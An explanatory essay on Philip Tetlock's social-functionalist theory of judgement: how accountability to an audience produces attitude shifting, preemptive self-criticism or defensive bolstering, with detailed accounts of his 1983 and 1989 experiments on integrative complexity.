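# Philip Tetlock's social-functionalist account of thought

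## Individual accounts of bias and Tetlock's objection to them

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued since the early 1980s that people think partly in order to get on with other people. Most psychologists who study judgement ask whether a person's conclusions are accurate or advance that person's interests. Tetlock also asks whom the person has to answer to. His position, called social functionalism, explains ways of thinking by what they do for the thinker, often for the thinker's standing with other people and institutions.

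Tetlock argues that psychologists who study only private thinking miss how people think when they must justify their views to others, which is also ordinary thinking and has regularities that experimenters can predict and test. Suppose a member of a grants committee reads five applications at home and picks a favourite, then learns the next morning that members will have to defend their choices aloud. Her thinking may now change even though the applications have not. If she knows which one the chair prefers, she may come to see more merit in it. If she has no idea what the others think, she may go back to the weak spot in her favourite's budget, because somebody is bound to ask about it. If she has already told everyone her choice, she will probably spend her time collecting reasons why she was right.

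### Scientists, economists and misers

William James suspected in 1890 that every psychological explanation rests on an assumption about what people are trying to accomplish by thinking and acting as they do. In *Intuitive Politicians, Theologians, and Prosecutors*, Tetlock (2002) applies this idea to research on judgement and choice, and finds that two such assumptions dominate it.

Individual accounts of judgement assume that people want to know what causes what. Tetlock calls this picture the intuitive scientist. It is central to attribution theory, the study of how ordinary people explain conduct, which was shaped mainly by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley. Suppose someone sees a colleague snap at a waiter. On Kelley's account, the observer considers, much as a scientist would, whether other people snap at this waiter, whether the colleague snaps at other waiters, and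 whether she did the same last week. If other people don't snap at this waiter but she consistently snaps at him and at others, the cause is probably her temper. Under a related rule, discounting, the observer gives less weight to one cause when another plausible one is present. If the waiter had just spilled soup on her, the outburst is weaker evidence about her character. People often break this rule by concluding too quickly that conduct comes from a stable trait when the situation would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this tendency overattribution, or the fundamental attribution error.

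For choice, the assumption is that people want as much as possible of whatever they value, and the picture is the intuitive economist. The formal standard here is subjective expected utility. For each option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome to the person (*u*) by the probability the person gives it (*p*), and add up the products:

SEU = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

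The rational choice is the option with the highest total. The theory lets people want anything but requires them to be consistent. Money that has been spent and can't be recovered is the same under every option, so it should never affect the choice. Someone who keeps paying for a failing project because of what it has already cost is committing the sunk-cost error.

Once there is a standard, researchers can measure how far people fall short of it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did this extensively in what became the heuristics-and-biases programme (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes three heuristics. In representativeness, people judge how probable it is that something belongs to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. In availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In anchoring,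 they estimate a quantity by starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman thought these rules economical and usually effective, but they focused on the errors, which are systematic and therefore predictable.

For example, in one of their problems, participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants learned that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while others learned that they came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for how evidence should change a belief, gives the odds that a person is an engineer as the odds before reading the description (70 to 30 or 30 to 70) multiplied by how many times more likely the description is for an engineer than for a lawyer. That multiplier is the same in both conditions, so the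 odds for any given description should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44.

A description that fits engineers twice as well as lawyers should produce a probability of about 82 per cent in the first group and about 46 per cent in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found essentially the same answers in both. They attributed this to representativeness, meaning that participants judged how much the person sounded like an engineer, which does not depend on how many engineers there are. Participants used the proportions correctly when they had no description to read, but an uninformative description was enough to make them ignore the proportions and answer about 50 per cent in both groups.

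A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a chosen standard, usually probability theory, scientific inference or expected utility. Careless errors scatter in every direction, so they are not biases. The usual explanation for bias is that mental effort is scarce and people use as little of it as they can, a view Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor nicknamed the "cognitive miser" in 1984.

Tetlock admires the programme he objects to. In *The Great Rationality Debate*, Tetlock and Mellers (2002) call it "psychology's leading intellectual export to the wider academic world" and list medical diagnosis, law, public opinion, international relations and microeconomics among the fields where scholars have a working knowledge of it.

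### What the isolated thinker leaves out

The accounts of people as scientists, economists and misers have much in common. In the typical experiment, a participant fills in a booklet, is not accountable to anyone for the answers, and is scored against a formula. In a 1985 chapter, Tetlock described this common ground using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that researchers build a programme around a "hard core" of assumptions that they do not test. According to the summary of the chapter in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock identified the hard core of the cognitive programme as mentalism and individualism, the assumptions that mental processes explain judgements and that the thing to study is one mind on its own.

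Tetlock has two objections to individual accounts of bias. The first is that they leave out a cause: outside the laboratory, people nearly always know that someone may ask them to explain themselves. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, describe this as an implicit or explicit constraint on virtually everything people do. If that constraint changes how people reason, then a bias measured in anonymous participants could be larger, smaller or absent in an office or a courtroom. Many critics had already accused cognitive psychologists of ignoring social settings. Tetlock and colleagues thought the accusation was fair but not much use until somebody specified which features of a setting change which habits of thought, and in what direction. They ran experiments to find out.

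Tetlock's other objection is to the standard for judging errors. In *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, Tetlock (2000) argues that whether a response counts as an error depends on what we suppose the person is trying to do. Ignoring the proportion of engineers is a mistake for someone trying to classify as many people correctly as possible. But if the proportion tracks race or ethnicity, a person may refuse to use it on principle, to defend equality, and that refusal is not obviously a failure of statistical reasoning.

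Tetlock reads other textbook errors in the same way. A manager who treats every lapse as a sign of character may be signalling that excuses will not work, as an "intuitive prosecutor" does when enforcing norms on other people. Someone who will not put a price on a human life may be protecting a sacred value, as an "intuitive theologian" does. A university administrator who announces that "excellence is diversity", instead of facing the trade-off between two conflicting goals as an economist would want, is behaving like an intuitive politician and staying on good terms with two constituencies.

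Tetlock's complaint about standards is more provocative than his complaint about causes, but also easier to abuse, because with some ingenuity one can find a goal that makes almost any error look sensible. It also barely applies to the original engineers-and-lawyers problem, where nobody's principles are at stake and participants who give the same answer for both groups have simply got the probabilities wrong. To support a social reading, Tetlock needs evidence of the goal that does not come from the error itself, such as evidence that the tendency grows when people have an audience to satisfy and shrinks when they have none. The complaint about standards therefore depends on the experiments prompted by the complaint about causes.

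In the 1985 chapter, as Psych Safety summarises it, Tetlock accepts that the cognitive account and his own are each valid within limits. He offers the picture of people as politicians to complement the picture of them as information processors. He also keeps the idea that people are cognitive misers, who save mental effort. When they know what their audience thinks, agreeing with it is about the easiest thing they can do.

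### Accountability and the functions of thought

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to someone else. That other person is the audience, which Tetlock also calls a "constituency". Because accountability is an expectation, it can affect a person's thinking before any conversation takes place, or even if none ever does. In the 1989 experiment, the conditions differed only in what participants heard beforehand. Some learned that their written thoughts were confidential and untraceable and would go to researchers at another institution. Others learned that they would be taped explaining and justifying their opinions to another participant.

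In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that accountability is not a single variable and defined it by the question of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". An employee who must explain a method to an open-minded stranger and one who must explain a loss to an angry boss are both accountable, but there is no reason to expect them to think in the same way. Tetlock said that accountability virtually always influences how people decide, but that only specialised and carefully designed forms make them more self-critical and less prone to bias, and that most forms do not improve judgement.

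A way of thinking is functional if it does something for the thinker, and there are at least three sorts of thing it might do. The committee member, for example, might stick with her favourite application after new information has made it look worse. Her reason might be epistemic, meaning that it concerns getting the world right: she judged the application carefully the first time and thinks one piece of bad news is weak evidence against it. It might be private, because admitting a mistake would hurt her self-esteem or clash with her picture of herself as consistent, even if nobody ever found out. Or it might be social, because her colleagues would think less of her for wavering. The social function of thought, in Tetlock's sense, is what a way of thinking does for a person's relations with other people and institutions, as opposed to its accuracy or private comfort.

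These explanations can all be true at once, which makes them hard to distinguish, but they lead to different predictions. A private motive should operate even in secret, while a social one should strengthen when there is an audience. Tetlock and colleagues expected both effects: people who had already committed themselves to a position would think about it more simply even when anonymous, and more simply still when they had to defend it. Such experiments can prove only so much, because people can imagine an audience even when they are alone. Someone who feels ashamed of wavering in private may be answering to a parent or an old teacher.

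### The sociological sources

Tetlock took the idea of an imagined audience more from sociology and social philosophy than from the psychology of his day. George Herbert Mead treated thinking as an inner conversation in which people respond to their own words as others would. Tetlock drew on this for his idea that people can answer critics' objections before anyone voices them. Simply Psychology's *Impression Management* summarizes Erving Goffman's 1959 theory as comparing social life to theatre, with people performing roles to keep interactions smooth and protect their self-worth. Tetlock adopted Goffman's audience and the performer's concern for its good opinion.

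Tetlock takes the idea of an "account" from Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman, who set it out in 1968. An account is what people offer when others question their conduct. It can be an excuse (it was wrong, but it was not really my fault) or a justification (I did it, and it was right). Tetlock and colleagues draw on this work to claim that people who cannot construct an acceptable account of their actions will face censure, and that how severe it is depends on the offence and the organisation's norms. Émile Durkheim argued that communities hold together through shared moral beliefs, some of them sacred, and that punishing offenders reaffirms those beliefs. Tetlock's models of people as prosecutors and as theologians both draw on this argument.

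### From the first experiments to the 2002 synthesis

Tetlock took his doctorate at Yale in 1979 with a thesis entitled *Attributions as Interpersonal Acts*, so he already suspected that explaining other people's behaviour is itself a social act. He went straight to the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor. According to his *Vita*, he moved to Ohio State University in 1996, returned to Berkeley in 2001 and has been at the University of Pennsylvania since 2011. Many readers will know him instead for his studies of how well experts predict political events and for *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner.

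Tetlock published his first accountability experiments in 1983. In one, people who expected to justify their views to someone whose opinions they did not know thought in more complex ways. In another, accountable people clung less to their first impressions. The 1985 chapter, *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*, turned these results into a research programme with its own hard core, the assumptions that accountability for conduct is a universal problem of social life and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

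In 1991 Tetlock defended the metaphor of "people as politicians" in an article. In 1992 he set out at length the social contingency model, which he had sketched in 1985 and which predicts how people respond to different kinds of accountability. In a 2002 synthesis in *Psychological Review*, he added the prosecutor and the theologian to the politician. This extended his 1985 account of people who have to answer for themselves to people who hold others to account and defend the values that make the rules worth obeying.

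These pictures share a condition that the 2002 article calls "embeddedness". Each person has relations with others that determine who answers to whom, for what, and under what rules. The committee member answers to the chair for her vote and to the funder for any conflict of interest, while colleagues in her own department may hope that she directs some money to them. The applicants answer to her. The rules also differ between relations: the chair may demand her reasons, while a disappointed applicant can perhaps expect only a polite letter. She may think like a politician when she faces the chair, like a prosecutor when she discovers that an applicant misspent the last grant, and like a theologian if somebody offers to buy a place on the shortlist. If Tetlock is right, she should reason differently when a different relation is uppermost in her mind, even if the evidence stays the same. The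 participant with the confidential booklet is then a rather special case, because a promise of anonymity has suspended most of those relations for an hour.

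## The social contingency model: how having to justify oneself shapes thought

The social contingency model is Tetlock's theory of the intuitive politician, the person who seeks the approval of those they must answer to. "Contingency" means that how someone thinks depends on the circumstances: who will want reasons, whether the thinker knows their views, and whether the thinker has already taken a position. In the 2002 article Tetlock builds the model from seven propositions:

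1. Everyone has to answer to somebody, if only to somebody they carry in their head.
2. People want the approval of those they answer to, and fear losing esteem more than they hope to gain it.
3. Four other motives limit that wish: to understand the world, to save effort, to gain from relationships and to keep one's integrity.
4. A response becomes likelier with the importance of the identity at stake, multiplied by the feasibility of claiming that identity at acceptable cost.
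5. The main responses are attitude shifting, preemptive self-criticism and defensive bolstering.
6. These responses reduce some biases and worsen others.
7. Observers disagree about which of the resulting tendencies are biases at all.

The claims about accountability and motives are background assumptions that no single experiment could refute. The model becomes testable through its rule linking features of the audience to the way people reason.

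### What people want from an audience

A rule affects conduct only if people may be asked whether they kept it. Because they expect to be asked, the rule can work with little policing. In the 1985 chapter, as Psych Safety reports, Tetlock called accountability "a critical rule and norm enforcement mechanism" that connects individual decision-makers to the systems they belong to. In their 2011 chapter on intelligence agencies, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe a chain of accountability in which analysts answer to managers for their errors, managers answer to agency heads for failing to catch them, and agencies answer to governments for bad guidance.

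Tetlock counts imagined audiences as well as real ones, which makes the claim that accountability is universal easier to defend but harder to test. On this view, a participant promised anonymity is still accountable, though less so than one who expects to defend their views on tape, so a small difference between the two doesn't prove that accountability matters little.

People want approval partly for its own sake. Tetlock points to evidence that children respond viscerally to frowns and angry looks from an early age, before they could have worked out what approval might get them. People also want approval because those who give it often control other things worth having.

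The fear of losing esteem should make intuitive politicians cautious. Suppose the grants committee member can back a sound, dull application or a brilliant one that is as likely to fail publicly as to succeed. If embarrassment over a failure matters more to her than admiration for an equal success, she will lean towards the dull one. This fits research that Tetlock and Mellers cite, some of it Tetlock's own, showing that accountability can make people more averse to risk and ambiguity.

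Wanting approval gives people a reason to agree with whoever is in front of them, but four other motives can interfere. The committee member wants to know which project would actually work, whatever the chair believes. She wants to avoid spending Sunday rereading budgets. She hopes to gain from her relationships, which may mean pleasing the chair or supporting a colleague who will owe her a favour. And she wants to think of herself as someone who said what she believed. Each of these motives can favour either agreeing or disagreeing with the chair. Wanting to understand, for example, is a reason to resist him if he is careless and to follow him if he knows the field better than she does.

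### Exchange, scheming and sincerity

The wish to gain from relationships is the part of the model closest to economics. Social exchange theory, which the sociologists George Homans and Peter Blau developed in the 1950s and 1960s, treats relationships as exchanges that can involve esteem or help as well as money. In Tetlock's version, people give an audience acceptable accounts of their conduct in return for its approval and often for resources it controls, such as jobs, votes or budgets.

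Tetlock and colleagues cite research on negotiation, for example, in which negotiators who expected to justify the outcome to the people they represented had more trouble reaching a compromise. Their explanation is that the constituents wanted toughness, so the negotiators refused concessions in order to look strong, which preserved their standing with their own side.

Tetlock treats exchange as only one motive among several. People seem to care about the opinions even of those who have nothing to offer them. If they sought approval only as a means of getting other things, they would not care, and the intuitive politician would be a kind of intuitive economist. In the 1989 experiment, the audience was just another participant, with no job or budget to give, yet the prospect of talking to that person was enough to change what participants wrote. An exchange theorist could reply that a pleasant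 conversation is itself a benefit, but this reply is hard to refute only because it counts anything a person might want from another as part of an exchange. Exchange also has moral limits, since communities forbid some trades and take offence when someone proposes them.

Tetlock places the politician model midway between Machiavellian scheming, in which people believe one thing and say another for advantage, and sincere conviction, in which the audience has no influence on what they believe. He told Government Executive that the term "strategic attitude shifting" makes the process sound more conscious than it sometimes is, and that people can move without noticing towards what they take to be the social centre of gravity. For example, a committee member might hear which application the chair prefers, reread it and sincerely find it better than she remembered. Her sincerity is not evidence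 against the chair's influence, so asking her whether she was trying to please him would reveal little about whether he had affected her judgement.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two ways attitude shifting could happen. It may be a habit so well practised that it takes almost no thought. Or it may come from perspective-taking: someone preparing to talk to a liberal imagines how a liberal thinks, liberal arguments come to mind more easily, and the person mistakes them for their own opinion. A habit should work whether or not people have had time to think, whereas perspective-taking should produce larger shifts in people who write down their thoughts before stating a position. People might even sincerely adopt part of the audience's view.

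### The rule, with a worked example

An identity, in this model, is a picture of oneself that one would like an audience to accept, such as "careful judge" or "agreeable colleague". Each response supports a different identity. Tetlock's rule can be written as a product:

strength of a response = importance of the identity × feasibility of claiming it at acceptable cost

The four limiting motives come in largely through the cost. Self-criticism takes effort, and shifting one's view may cost some integrity.

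Suppose the committee member has a favourite application and must discuss it on Monday. The numbers in this example are invented. Importance runs from 0 to 10, and feasibility from 0 (hopeless or far too demanding) to 1 (easy). She rates the importance of being an agreeable colleague at 8, being a careful judge at 7, and being someone who stands by her word at 6. These importance ratings stay the same when the audience changes.

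| Response, and the identity it supports | She knows the chair's view | She knows nobody's view | The committee has her signed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude shifting (agreeable colleague) | 8 × 0.9 = **7.2** | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Preemptive self-criticism (careful judge) | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 7 × 0.7 = **4.9** | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 |
| Defensive bolstering (stands by her word) | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 6 × 0.9 = **5.4** |

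When she knows the chair's view, agreeing with him is easy and saves her an evening's work, so attitude shifting scores highest. When she knows nobody's view, she has nothing to agree with, and the best way to look competent is to find the objections before somebody else does, so self-criticism scores highest. Once the committee has her signed ranking, changing her mind or dwelling on the flaws in her choice would look like weakness, while collecting reasons in its favour takes little effort, so bolstering scores highest.

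Multiplication means that a goal someone cannot reach has little influence, however much they care about it. If being agreeable became as important to her as it could be (10 instead of 8), the score for shifting would rise by 1.8 when she knows the chair's view but by only 0.4 when she knows nobody's, and self-criticism would still score much higher in the second case. Raising the stakes therefore has no single effect. An audience that made all three identities twice as important would double every score, and so double the lead of whichever response the circumstances already favoured. This may explain why pressure from above makes some people careful and others obsequious or defensive.

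The rule can account for differences between people through how much an identity matters to them. If being agreeable mattered half as much to her (4 instead of 8), shifting would score 3.6 against 3.5 for self-criticism, and she might well think hard even though she knew what the chair wanted. Tetlock and colleagues explored a similar prediction, that people who are anxious about their public image would be more inclined to shift. They also explored whether dogmatic people, who tend to think in rigid either-or terms, would bolster more and criticise themselves less. That seems to be a difference in effort, since seeing the other side is more work for some people than for others.

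Feasibility depends on what the audience is like as well as on whether someone knows its opinion. Tetlock and Mellers note that audiences differ in status, in whether they are collaborative or adversarial, in how well they tolerate dissent, and in how strongly they react to success and failure. If the chair is known to despise yes-men, agreeing with him is a poor way to win his respect.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody can observe importance or feasibility directly, so a researcher who infers them from what a person did can make the rule fit any behaviour. In Tetlock's experiments, the experimenter avoids this by telling only some participants what their audience thinks, and predicting how the two groups' answers will differ before seeing any of them.

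Even then, people may combine responses. A person facing strangers may guess their views, shift towards them and also think hard about the objections. Tetlock and colleagues expected this to produce a complex, middle-ground position. A lazier person could reach the same position by picking the midpoint of the scale, where nobody will disagree sharply. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire, so a test of the model has to examine people's reasoning as well as their conclusions.

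### Thought as a rehearsal of public justification

Tetlock explains how a future conversation can affect present thought by treating thinking as itself a kind of conversation. In the 1999 review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock recommend treating thought as "internalized dialogue". The idea comes partly from Mead and partly from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children first use language with other people, then talk aloud to themselves as they work, and finally do so silently. On this view, reasoning develops out of conversation with others and keeps some of its form.

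The committee member might therefore prepare for Monday by asking herself why she prefers this application, answering that the pilot results are strong, and then imagining a colleague's objection that the pilot had only twelve participants. If she has no answer, she may change her mind. The US National Science Foundation's summary of Tetlock's proposal for a further series of 12 experiments listed two key functions of such thinking: judging how justifiable each option is, and producing compelling justifications for one's opinions and decisions (NSF, 1995). People can do the first before they decide and the second afterwards, which is roughly the difference between self-criticism and bolstering.

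How people think should depend heavily on the audience they imagine having to answer to. If they know its opinion, they can predict its objections, or avoid them by agreeing with it. If they do not know its views, it could object to anything, so they have to consider several points of view.

Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The idea of inner dialogue makes that distinction less sharp, since rehearsing what one will say is a form of thinking, but it doesn't remove it. The member who notices the chair's preference and simply repeats it has rehearsed nothing. People also make many judgements too quickly for any dialogue, including the judgement that a person sounds like an engineer. Inner dialogue is a plausible account of deliberate reasoning and of how people review their first impressions, but a less plausible account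 of where those impressions come from.

### When the model predicts self-criticism

People who design institutions usually hope for preemptive self-criticism, which requires several conditions at once. The person must not yet have committed to a position. They must not know the audience's views, or its members must disagree. The audience must also be knowledgeable, powerful and entitled to ask for reasons.

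Each condition rules out an easier way of coping. People who have not yet committed themselves have no position to defend, and if they do not know the audience's views, they cannot simply adopt them. A knowledgeable audience will notice a weak argument, so a superficial answer is risky, and a powerful audience is worth the effort of persuading. If the audience has no right to ask, people may resent the demand instead of thinking harder. Tetlock has noted that people can also protest against the terms on which they must answer, and that others may see the protest as a legitimate complaint or as self-serving whining.

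People also need to know that they are accountable before they form a view. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, people judged evidence from a murder trial, and accountability made them more careful only if they learned of it before they saw the evidence. In the interview with Government Executive, Tetlock called the helpful combination "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", and added that people must respect the audience.

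Conflicting views in an audience prompt careful thought less reliably than unknown views do. If half the committee wants one application and half wants another, the member may look for a position that answers both camps. She may instead find it easier to postpone the vote or let somebody else decide, which spares her both the criticism and the thinking.

According to Psych Safety, Tetlock's 1985 chapter discussed a way of organising decisions that the political scientist Alexander George had called multiple advocacy, which Tetlock singled out. Advocates from different parts of an organisation debate the options in a structured and balanced way, and the top leaders do not reveal their views. In the model's terms, this silence makes it harder for subordinates to please their leaders by agreeing with them. It is also hard to maintain, because leaders have histories and favourites, and people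 who depend on them get good at guessing what they think.

### Effects on bias, and the quarrel over standards

Each response should affect bias differently. Attitude shifting changes the conclusion without necessarily improving the reasoning. Self-criticism should reduce errors that come from settling on an answer too early, and bolstering should make it harder for people to admit a mistake. The model therefore predicts that accountability has no single, general effect on bias. Tetlock already held this view in 1985, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research to test it. The proposal describes accountability as a possible means of "debiasing" under certain conditions, and its targets included overconfidence, the fundamental attribution error and people's reluctance to admit that their values conflict.

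People can disagree about whether a change in judgement is an improvement. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are spreading nuclear weapons from countries that are not, and who differ only in how much evidence they need before they raise the alarm. Pressure from above might change an analyst's threshold without making them any better at telling the countries apart. The most alarmist analyst makes many more false accusations but misses fewer real cases. To call this analyst biased, one needs a view about how much worse a missed weapons programme is than a false alarm, and one cannot get that view from skill at reading evidence.

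The 1995 proposal to NSF goes further and predicts that accountability can change what people see as an error. It may do so by making them think like prosecutors instead of scientists, or by bringing the norms of conversation to mind. In conversation, for example, people assume that what others tell them is relevant. A study participant who gives weight to an uninformative description may be following that norm, though this can still lead to a wrong answer.

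### How the model changed between 1985 and 2002

In the simpler 1985 version, Tetlock derived the three responses from the two assumptions in its hard core and the idea that people save mental effort. He accepted that real situations mix the conditions and that personality probably matters, but he gave no general rule for weighing one motive against another. He called the careful response both "preemptive self-criticism" and "vigilant thought", and used the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's term "retrospective rationality" for people's efforts to justify what they had already done.

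In 1992 Tetlock set out the theory in explicit postulates, in which the wish for approval competes with other motives and the balance between them determines the response. The 2002 statement keeps this structure. It explains the choice of response by which identities people can claim without unacceptable consequences, and covers the dispute over standards in a separate proposition.

The most important change is that saving effort became one motive among several. In 1985 it was the starting point, so people thought hard only when they had no easy way out. By 2002 people could also think hard because they wanted to understand something. Tetlock and colleagues had already allowed in 1989 that people who knew their audience's views might be more thoughtful than the model suggested. The later version can accommodate this, but it also gives researchers more motives to choose from when a prediction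 fails.

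## Three responses to an audience: conforming, self-criticism and self-justification

To test the social contingency model, Tetlock had to score people's reasoning as well as their conclusions. He used integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how many perspectives people distinguish and how far they connect them.

### Scoring how people reason

A trained reader scores a passage on differentiation, the number of distinct considerations the writer takes into account, and integration, how far the writer works out the connections between them. Integration requires differentiation, because someone who sees only one consideration has nothing to connect.

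Tetlock and colleagues illustrated the scale with participants' answers about capital punishment from their 1989 experiment. One participant called it barbaric, cited the commandment against killing, and said they did not know why some people found this so hard to understand. That answer scored 1, because the participant applied one principle and recognised nothing on the other side. Another was "of two minds", feeling that some crimes are disgusting enough to deserve death but that imperfect courts might execute an innocent person. That answer scored 3, because the participant saw two considerations but did not connect them. An answer that scored 5 noted that victims and criminals see the issue differently, and supported the death penalty only when guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious, conditions that give weight to both sides.

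Scores of 2, 4 and 6 mark transitions between these levels. To score 7, a writer has to recognise that the connections between considerations themselves depend on other things. In Tetlock's example, from *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (1984), a politician talking about budgets describes a tension between paying for welfare and stimulating private business, says no simple rule resolves it, and explains that the priorities change from year to year with the pound, the trade balance and unemployment.

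A high score does not mean that the reasoning is right. Tetlock points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith made highly complex arguments for opposite economic systems. *Finding uncommon ground* (2021), a study of extremist online forums, gives a simpler example. The sentence "The car is (definitely) black" would score 1, and a sentence that calls the car black but adds that it has a white stripe would score 3, whatever the car looks like. The participant who called the death penalty barbaric may well have the better view of it.

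In *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), the psychologist Peter Suedfeld describes integrative complexity as a state, a feature of someone's thinking in a particular situation and time, and distinguishes it from conceptual complexity, which is a stable trait. If integrative complexity is a state, an experimenter should be able to raise or lower it by changing whom people expect to meet.

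### The 1983 study

In Tetlock's *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial social issues and then marked their attitudes on scales. Some expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify their attitudes to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know.

As Psych Safety summarises the results, people who knew they would face a liberal or a conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who did not know their audience's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently trying to anticipate what a critic might say. Both groups expected to have to justify themselves, so a general rise in effort or nerves can't explain why only those who did not know their audience's views thought in more complex ways.

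Some people who knew their audience's views did not shift toward those views, and they reasoned in more complex ways than the people who did. This fits the idea that agreeing saves effort, since someone who intends to disagree has to prepare an answer.

All participants in the 1983 study wrote down their thoughts before giving their attitudes, so the study could not show how accountability affects people who have already taken a position. Testing this was the main addition in 1989.

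### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions, about 40 in each. Everyone considered affirmative action quotas, a proposal to charge tuition at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. A quarter expected no conversation. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these knew nothing about the other person, some learned that the person was consistently liberal (for affirmative action and the freeze, against tuition and capital punishment), and some learned that the person held the opposite view on all four issues.

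Half of the participants in each audience condition had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues and then rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. Everyone learned whether they were accountable, and to whom, before writing or rating anything. Accountable participants had to sign their names, and the experimenters told them that the discussion partner would see their ratings. The experimenters promised participants in every condition that their written thoughts would stay confidential.

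Two trained scorers rated the thoughts for complexity and agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87. When they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the one who knew neither the hypotheses nor which condition a passage came from. The researchers also measured how one-sided each person's thoughts were by counting liberal and conservative thoughts and dividing the larger count by the total number of thoughts, including neutral ones. Someone who listed three liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.75.

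These are the averages across the four issues. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Order and audience | Complexity (1–7) | One-sidedness (0–1) | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Attitude (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thoughts first** | | | | | |
| No audience | 1.56 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 5.49 |
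| Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 4.37 |
| **Attitudes first** | | | | | |
| No audience | 1.64 | 0.86 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 1.39 | 0.88 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 4.67 |

As the model predicted, people showed preemptive self-criticism when they faced an unknown audience and wrote before committing themselves. They averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for those who also wrote first but had no audience. They also scored significantly higher than people who wrote first for a liberal or a conservative, and higher than every group that had given its attitudes first. The pattern was significant on three of the four issues and went in the same direction on the fourth, tuition. People with an unknown audience averaged 4.68 on the attitude scale, close to the 4.80 of people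 with no audience, so most of them evidently did not just retreat to the safe midpoint of 4.

People who had written down their thoughts first also shifted their attitudes towards their audience's. They averaged 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal audience and 4.37 with a conservative one. The shift towards the liberal audience was larger, which is unsurprising because most participants were already liberal and, according to the researchers, probably less willing to be seen moving right.

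The evidence for defensive bolstering came from people who had rated the policies before writing. Their complexity scores averaged 1.64 without an audience. Accountability lowered the average to 1.39 with an unknown audience, 1.32 with a liberal one and 1.47 with a conservative one. The result for the conservative audience is the least secure, since chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. People accountable to an audience with unknown views showed the most complex thinking in the experiment if they had not yet taken a position, and some of the simplest if they had.

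Committed people also listed more thoughts on their own side, averaging 2.16 liberal thoughts compared with 1.72 for people who wrote first. Their attitudes also correlated more strongly with the number of liberal thoughts they listed (0.74 compared with 0.60).

Accountable participants were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uncomfortable with the experiment, but they also liked it more and had more fun. The way people reasoned depended on the audience's views and on whether they wrote first. These feelings depended on neither, so nervousness alone is a poor explanation of the results.

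### Results that did not fit

People who rated the policies immediately hardly shifted their attitudes, so shifting did not behave like an unthinking habit, even though Tetlock's name for the rule behind it, the acceptability heuristic, suggests one. Their average attitudes ranged only from 4.50 to 4.71 across the four audience conditions, and the differences were not significant. They knew about their audience, and accountability affected what they wrote a few minutes later, so they had not simply missed the instructions.

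Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the shift came mostly from perspective-taking, as people prepared for the conversation. The thoughts that participants listed support this. On average, people expecting a liberal wrote 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones, while people expecting a conservative wrote 1.49 liberal thoughts and 0.93 conservative ones. When the researchers controlled for the number of thoughts of each kind, the audience's effect on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. Part of the shift may therefore have been for show, especially since the partner would see the ratings but not the thoughts.

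However, the experiment can't separate the effect of perspective-taking from the effect of time. People who wrote first had a chance to reason like a liberal, but they also had some minutes to get used to the idea of meeting one. A further condition could have separated the two by telling people about their audience and then giving them an unrelated task for the same number of minutes. If those people also shifted, time alone would be enough to produce the shift.

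The results more directly contradicted the researchers' expectation that commitment alone would simplify thought somewhat, even in private. With no audience, complexity was slightly higher after commitment (1.64) than before it (1.56). Scores this low have little room to fall, but they did fall among accountable people, so the bottom of the scale can't be the whole explanation. Commitment did seem to have some effect in private, since unaccountable people listed 2.26 liberal thoughts when they rated the policies first and 1.75 when they wrote first. They apparently found more reasons for their side while still considering the other.

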